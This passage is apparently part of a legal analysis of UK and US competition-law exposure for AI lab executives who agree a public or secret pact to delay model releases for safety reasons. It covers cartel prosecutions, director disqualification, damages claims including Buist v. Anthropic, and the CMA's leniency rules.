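Juries do not always follow such directions. Stephan mentions that one jury acquitted Extinction Rebellion protesters in 2021 after the judge had said they had no defence in law, and that another acquitted four people who toppled a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston. He suspects that removing dishonesty from the cartel offence might even make convictions less likely, because jurors can no longer see what is morally wrong with the conduct.

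Some evidence points the other way. O'Regan cites a University of East Anglia survey in which 79 per cent of respondents thought price-fixing was harmful and deserved punishment, and 76 per cent supported making it a crime. The judge who sentenced Snee said that people involved in cartels "must expect prison sentences". But people who disapprove of price-fixing may feel differently about an agreement to delay for safety.

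The investigation also took a great deal of work and led to only one suspended sentence. By O'Regan's account, it involved 70 witness statements, 49,000 pages of disclosure, and raids on five sites with help from six police forces. The CMA conceded in *Criminal cartel enforcement after galvanised steel tanks* (2015) that proving dishonesty in older cases might be harder than even it had expected.

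Cooper pleaded guilty to taking part in a secret arrangement among concrete drainage manufacturers to fix prices and share out customers between 2006 and 2013. There was no trial, so no jury tested the CMA's evidence. Several people had taken part in the cartel, but the CMA charged only him. Prosecutors can therefore charge one executive in a pact without charging everyone else who joined it.

The authorities have also dropped several investigations without charging anyone. In 2011 they closed investigations into commercial vehicles, farm products and the car industry. O'Regan reports that they closed two more, in sectors they did not name, after the steel tank acquittals.

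### No known charges under the amended offence

Nobody appears to have been charged under the offence as amended in 2014. O'Regan found no such case in May 2017, and none of the seven criminal investigations that Stephan found on the CMA's website in July 2022 involved such a charge. The Legal 500's 2026 guide calls criminal prosecutions "relatively rare" and gives the steel tanks case as its example. The CMA does not publicise every investigation, so an undisclosed one could be under way.

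Lawyers had expected more prosecutions. A January 2014 post on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog predicted that they would increase. After the 2015 acquittals, Norton Rose Fulbright's *Criminal cartel offence in UK* still said managers were more likely to face personal sanctions under the new law, even if juries remained unconvinced. In *Stephen Blake on the UK steel tanks criminal cartel case*, Blake, a CMA official, said the dishonesty requirement had made the offence harder to prosecute and reduced the number of cases.

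If the dishonesty requirement had been the main obstacle, removing it should have produced at least a few prosecutions by now. Cartels can take years to come to light, which explains a slow start but hardly explains twelve years without a known charge. Stephan suggests that the cost, length and uncertainty of criminal cases probably matter too. Civil cases let the CMA fine the companies without persuading a jury.

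O'Regan asked why prosecutors had not prosecuted individuals even where companies had admitted to hardcore cartels. In 2016, the CMA found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had used pricing software to avoid undercutting each other. It did not prosecute Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, although American prosecutors indicted him over similar conduct. If the CMA did not prosecute over a straightforward price-fixing deal, it seems even less likely to prosecute over a public agreement on AI safety.

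### What the CMA is concentrating on now

AI safety pacts are not among the CMA's stated cartel priorities. The Legal 500 lists three: bid-rigging for public contracts, agreements between employers about pay and hiring, and collusion through algorithms or shared data services. In March 2026, for instance, the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott over information the hotel chains may have shared through a data company. The same guide reports that the CMA has few civil cartel investigations open.

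The Competition and Markets Authority is also willing to settle a case without finding wrongdoing. In October 2025 it closed a case against seven housebuilders suspected of sharing sensitive information, after they promised to stop and to pay £100 million towards affordable housing.

In its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026), the CMA says it intends to target conduct that prevents innovative firms from entering markets and growing, which could include a pact whose safeguards only the largest labs could afford. But it also wants to enable "legitimate business collaboration", and invites evidence that fear of competition law is discouraging useful projects. Its main interest there is in the government's priority industries and environmental agreements, though AI labs could reasonably ask for the same help. The plan's section on competition enforcement gives fines and director disqualification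 as examples of outcomes and does not mention prosecution.

When choosing cases, the CMA considers whether it is the best-placed body to act, what resources it has and how risky the case would be. All three would count against prosecuting an AI safety pact, because ministers and the AI Security Institute are already dealing with AI safety, the investigation would be enormous, and a failed trial of well-known executives would be humiliating.

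The CMA does not appear to have commented publicly on AI companies coordinating over safety. Its statement on AI of 24 November (CMA, 2026) concerned consumer protection and the UK launch of Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta. Law360 reported that American officials have discussed the subject in public. The CMA's silence may mean only that there is no firm pact to comment on, so executives can't assume that the CMA approves.

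### Why a low risk may not be low enough

A reasonable guess is that an announced pact with no hidden terms would have around a 1 per cent chance of leading to prosecution. Four prosecutions are too few to support a proper estimate, and none of them involved anything similar. The risk may be higher than past cases suggest, because many cartels escape prosecution by going undetected and this pact would be public.

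The CMA can revise its prosecution guidance at any time. *Cartel offence prosecution* (2014), the official web page for the guidance, lists no update since publication on 12 March 2014, but after twelve years the guidance is at least as likely to be due for revision as to be permanent. The guidance also does not promise that any particular kind of case is safe, and the CMA states that it has not tried to list the cases it will or will not prosecute.

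Enforcement priorities have changed before. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons noted that the CMA's 2015–16 plan signalled a clear focus on criminal cartel cases. In 2017, according to O'Regan, the CMA was still considering new cases over conduct since April 2014. A scandal involving AI companies, or a government that wanted to look tough on them, could revive that interest.

English law sets no time limit for prosecuting a serious offence like this one. Snee appeared in court in January 2014 on a charge covering conduct going back to 2004. Executives who signed a pact in 2027 might therefore have to justify it to prosecutors in 2037. By then the models they held back could look harmless, and people might remember the delay mainly as a favour to the largest companies.

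An investigation can be an ordeal even for executives who are acquitted. The authorities searched the steel tank companies' premises in November 2012, and the jury did not acquit Dean and Stringer until June 2015.

A lawyer advising an AI lab also has to say whether the pact is legal, and a small chance of prosecution does not make it so. If the lawyer thinks section 188 might cover the pact, the sensible advice is to publish a Gazette notice before the pact takes effect. A notice costs so little that the advice would be the same if the chance of prosecution were one in a thousand.

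## What else can happen to executives if no one is prosecuted?

Executives who never face a criminal charge can still be barred from running a company in the UK for up to 15 years. The exclusions in section 188A and the defences in section 188B apply only to the cartel offence, so even a fully compliant Gazette notice does not protect anyone from the civil rules. If a pact breaks the Chapter I prohibition, the CMA can fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and seek to disqualify its directors. Customers can also claim damages, including through class actions.

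### The test for disqualifying a director

The CMA can ask a court to disqualify a director under section 9A of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986. Mondaq lists two conditions: the director's company has broken competition law, and his or her conduct as a director makes him or her unfit to be involved in managing a company. If the court finds both, it must disqualify the director. The court does not need a criminal conviction and applies the civil standard of proof.

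To decide whether a director is unfit, the court considers whether he or she:

- contributed to the breach
- had reasonable grounds to suspect the breach and took no steps to prevent it
- did not know about the breach but ought to have known.

A chief executive who negotiated the release-delay pact clearly contributed to it, and under this test it would not matter whether he or she knew that the pact broke the law. The second ground is a bigger problem for the rest of the board, because openness puts more people at risk of disqualification even though it protects them from prosecution. An outside director may honestly not know what the sales team is doing in a secret cartel. But if the chief executive announced the pact on stage, every director heard about it, and any who then asked no questions could be disqualified.

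Section 9A has no legal-advice defence, but a court would be reluctant to find a director unfit for relying on careful advice that the pact's benefits exempted it from the civil ban. If the pact is exempt, there is no breach and the court cannot disqualify anyone under section 9A. A pact's benefits could therefore protect directors from disqualification, even though those benefits are irrelevant to guilt under section 188.

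The disqualification power covers only directors. These include people who act as directors without the title, and "shadow directors", whose instructions a board usually follows. A chief scientist who agreed a training cap but had no such role probably could not be disqualified, but could still be prosecuted under section 188.

A disqualified person cannot be a director or take part in managing a company without a court's permission. Breaking the ban is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

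### How often the CMA disqualifies directors

The CMA and its predecessor had held this power since 2003 but had disqualified only three directors by the end of 2018, according to *The CMA's director disqualification power* (2020), a review by the law firm Bristows. The CMA disqualified six more in 2019.

The first case, which the law firm Sheppard Mullin dates to December 2016, ended in a five-year ban for Daniel Aston, the managing director of the poster seller Trod. The CMA did not prosecute him. The law firm Gowling WLG says he gave a binding undertaking after the CMA said it intended to seek an order. The CMA took no action against the directors of the other poster seller because their company had leniency.

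An undertaking has the same effect as a court order, and most directors have chosen to give one. Herbert Smith Freehills says this is because the CMA will normally consider a shorter ban, and because it does not try to recover its investigation costs if the director offers the undertaking before court proceedings start. In the first contested case, in July 2020, the High Court disqualified an estate agent, Michael Martin, for seven years.

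The CMA (2025) reported that 24 directors had been disqualified in 12 years in cases involving leniency applicants. This figure leaves out cases in which nobody applied for leniency, so the total may well be higher, although the Legal 500 presents 24 as the total. Even 24 is more than twice the number of people ever charged with the cartel offence. A post on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018) had predicted that the CMA would rely more on disqualification because criminal convictions were uncertain and required stronger proof.

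Recent disqualifications arose from cases about construction services, a prescription drug and roofing materials, and none appears to have involved an agreement made for safety reasons. Disqualification over an announced safety pact is more likely than prosecution, but still unlikely. The CMA would first have to show that the pact broke the civil ban, and the companies would have serious arguments that it was exempt.

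### Directors of foreign companies

The power probably reaches directors of some foreign companies, though no competition case appears to have tested this. In the 1986 Act, "company" includes an unregistered company that a British court could wind up, and English courts have been willing to wind up foreign companies with a sufficient connection to England. An American lab with a large London office and many British customers might have such a connection. Living abroad does not necessarily protect a director. In *Re Seagull Manufacturing (No 2)* (1994), which concerned an insolvent company, the High Court held that it could disqualify a director even if both the director and the conduct were outside the country.

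The CMA could avoid some of this uncertainty if a lab's British subsidiary had taken part in the breach. It could clearly act against the subsidiary's directors, and it might also be able to act against an American chief executive who was not on the subsidiary's board but whose instructions the board always followed.

The practical effect of a ban would depend largely on where the executive works. It could end the career of someone who runs a lab from London. An executive in San Francisco would have to stop managing the British subsidiary but could probably keep their main job. The ban might legally cover the American parent too, if a British court could wind it up, but that would probably be very hard to enforce in California.

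### A published notice as evidence

The main drawback of openness is that it helps claimants. A notice that satisfies section 188A has to name the companies and describe the pact plainly enough to show why it might be a cartel. Claimants could therefore start with the companies' own statement that they had agreed to withhold particular products, whereas claimants against a secret cartel may spend years trying to prove that an agreement existed.

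The notice would not prove the whole claim, because companies that write that a pact "might be" of the kind covered by section 188 do not admit that it breaks the Chapter I prohibition. Claimants would still have to show that the pact's object or effect was to restrict competition and that it caused them a loss. They could support the first point with the Court of Appeal's remark in *IB v R* that arrangements meeting the definition in section 188(2) would very probably be harmful by nature. Loss would be harder to prove, because a subscriber would have to estimate the value of six months' access to a model that no customer had ever used.

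Companies can reduce the damage by explaining their safety reasons in the notice and stating that they believe the pact is exempt. But if they describe the restriction vaguely, they may lose the exclusion. This creates a conflict of interest, because vague wording helps a company worried about damages but increases an executive's risk of prison. An executive may want a separate lawyer to check the wording.

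The notice helps the companies in one respect, because few claimants could say after a public notice that they had no way of knowing about the infringement. Claimants in England generally have six years to sue, and according to The Legal 500 the period starts only when the infringement has ended and they could reasonably have known about it.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Customers can also sue without a notice. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, not their executives.

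The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Stan reports that they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Their complaint cites no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

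The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. A day later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that joint work with the other two labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. According to the Associated Press, the complaint traces the coordination to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

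The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007), a complaint under section 1 has had to include facts that make an agreement plausible, and executives who publicly support the same policy have not necessarily promised one another anything. Musk's "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to delaying any model. Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because several weeks of joint work suggests more than an exchange of posts, though the companies could have spent those weeks discussing outside evaluators. If the companies had signed the release-delay pact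 and published a notice, the plaintiffs could easily show an agreement.

The four companies did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment on 19 September. There appear to be no later public reports of their formal answers, a ruling or a settlement, so the case was presumably still at an early stage in early December 2026.

Executives could in theory also face prison in the United States, because breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act is a crime. Only the Justice Department can bring that charge, and it normally does so only for price-fixing, bid-rigging and market-sharing.

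### Immunity for the first company to report

A company that comes to believe its pact is an illegal cartel can try to protect itself and its executives by reporting it. The CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) sets out the rules, which took effect on 28 October 2025.

| Applicant | Company's fine | Criminal immunity for staff who cooperate | Protection from disqualification for directors who cooperate |
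|---|---|---|---|
| First to report, before any investigation | None | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| First to apply after an investigation has begun | Possible reduction, unlikely to exceed 75 per cent | Possible in exceptional cases | Possible |
| Second or later | Possible reduction of up to 50 per cent | Possible for particular individuals in exceptional cases | Possible |

The guarantee for the first company covers current and former employees and directors anywhere in the world, whatever part they played. In return, the company must hand over its evidence, cooperate until every case and appeal is over, leave the cartel and eventually admit taking part. The CMA may still seek to disqualify a director who lost their seat on the board for opposing the leniency application, which could matter to a chief executive who believes in a safety pact.

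A company that coerced another into joining a cartel cannot have full immunity. The CMA sets a high bar for coercion and has never refused full immunity on this ground. But one of its examples of coercion is a large company that refuses to supply something a small rival needs to stay in business, so a lab that also rents out computing power would need to be careful about how it persuaded smaller labs to join a pact.

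Later applicants can expect little criminal protection because the CMA already has some evidence and may not need theirs. Their directors used to receive automatic immunity from disqualification, but the 2025 changes ended that, according to *CMA Updates Cartels Leniency Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The lack of criminal immunity may matter less than it seems, since the CMA says it is unlikely to start a criminal investigation once a civil one has begun.

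The CMA grants an individual criminal immunity through a no-action letter, a written notice under section 190(4) of the Enterprise Act 2002. The letter prevents anyone, including the Serious Fraud Office, from prosecuting that person in England, Wales or Northern Ireland for the cartel offence it describes, except in circumstances stated in the letter. The CMA can revoke the letter if the person stops cooperating. The CMA sends these letters when it is considering a prosecution, so executives in a purely civil case may never receive one. The CMA (2014) warns that it cannot guarantee individuals immunity for offences prosecuted in Scotland.

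### Innovation and public announcements

The 2025 guidance covers arrangements "restricting competitors' abilities or incentives to innovate" and gives sustainability goals only as an example, whereas The Legal 500's summary mentions only innovation aimed at sustainability. The guidance's wording describes the training-limit pact better than either limb of section 188, but it applies only if the object of the agreement is to restrict competition, which the labs would dispute. Guidance also cannot widen the criminal offence, and the CMA offers criminal immunity only for conduct that would amount to that offence.

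The guidance also treats some public announcements as possible cartel activity, if competitors use them to signal their plans or to give one another something to coordinate around. Labs that paused one after another following a series of carefully worded blog posts could therefore face a civil cartel investigation, even if nobody could prove an agreement under section 188.

### Could the reward for reporting unsettle a safety pact?

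The CMA wants leniency to break up cartels by "sowing distrust" among their members, and leniency could do the same to a secret safety pact. Suppose three labs privately agree to hold back their next models, and one of them runs short of money. If that lab is the first to report the pact, it secures immunity for itself and its executives. Immunity also requires it to leave the pact, so it can release its model while the other two deal with investigators. Each lab would know that the others could do the same.

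An employee could also apply for immunity on their own before the company does, and the company could then no longer get guaranteed immunity. The Legal 500 notes that the CMA also pays informants up to £250,000. Some of the many people who work at AI labs would object to a secret pact on principle.

If the pact is public, the reward for reporting it mostly disappears. The CMA no longer offers the guarantee once it has enough information to establish the cartel activity, and a Gazette notice alone might provide that. Similarly, the CMA excludes most restrictions between suppliers and customers from leniency because they tend to be visible and so, over time, "self-detecting".

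A lab that thought its pact was lawful could not apply for leniency just in case the CMA disagreed. Applicants must genuinely intend to admit cartel activity, and the CMA rejects those who report the facts but deny that they amount to a cartel. The lab could ask for guidance anonymously, and the CMA might confirm that it would not consider a criminal case on the facts described. But there are so few leading AI labs that the CMA would probably guess which one was asking.

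If a public pact had secret terms, the labs would again have a reason to race to report them. For example, the CMA would not learn from a notice about release dates that the labs had also privately promised not to cut their prices, so the first lab to report that promise could still receive full immunity for it.
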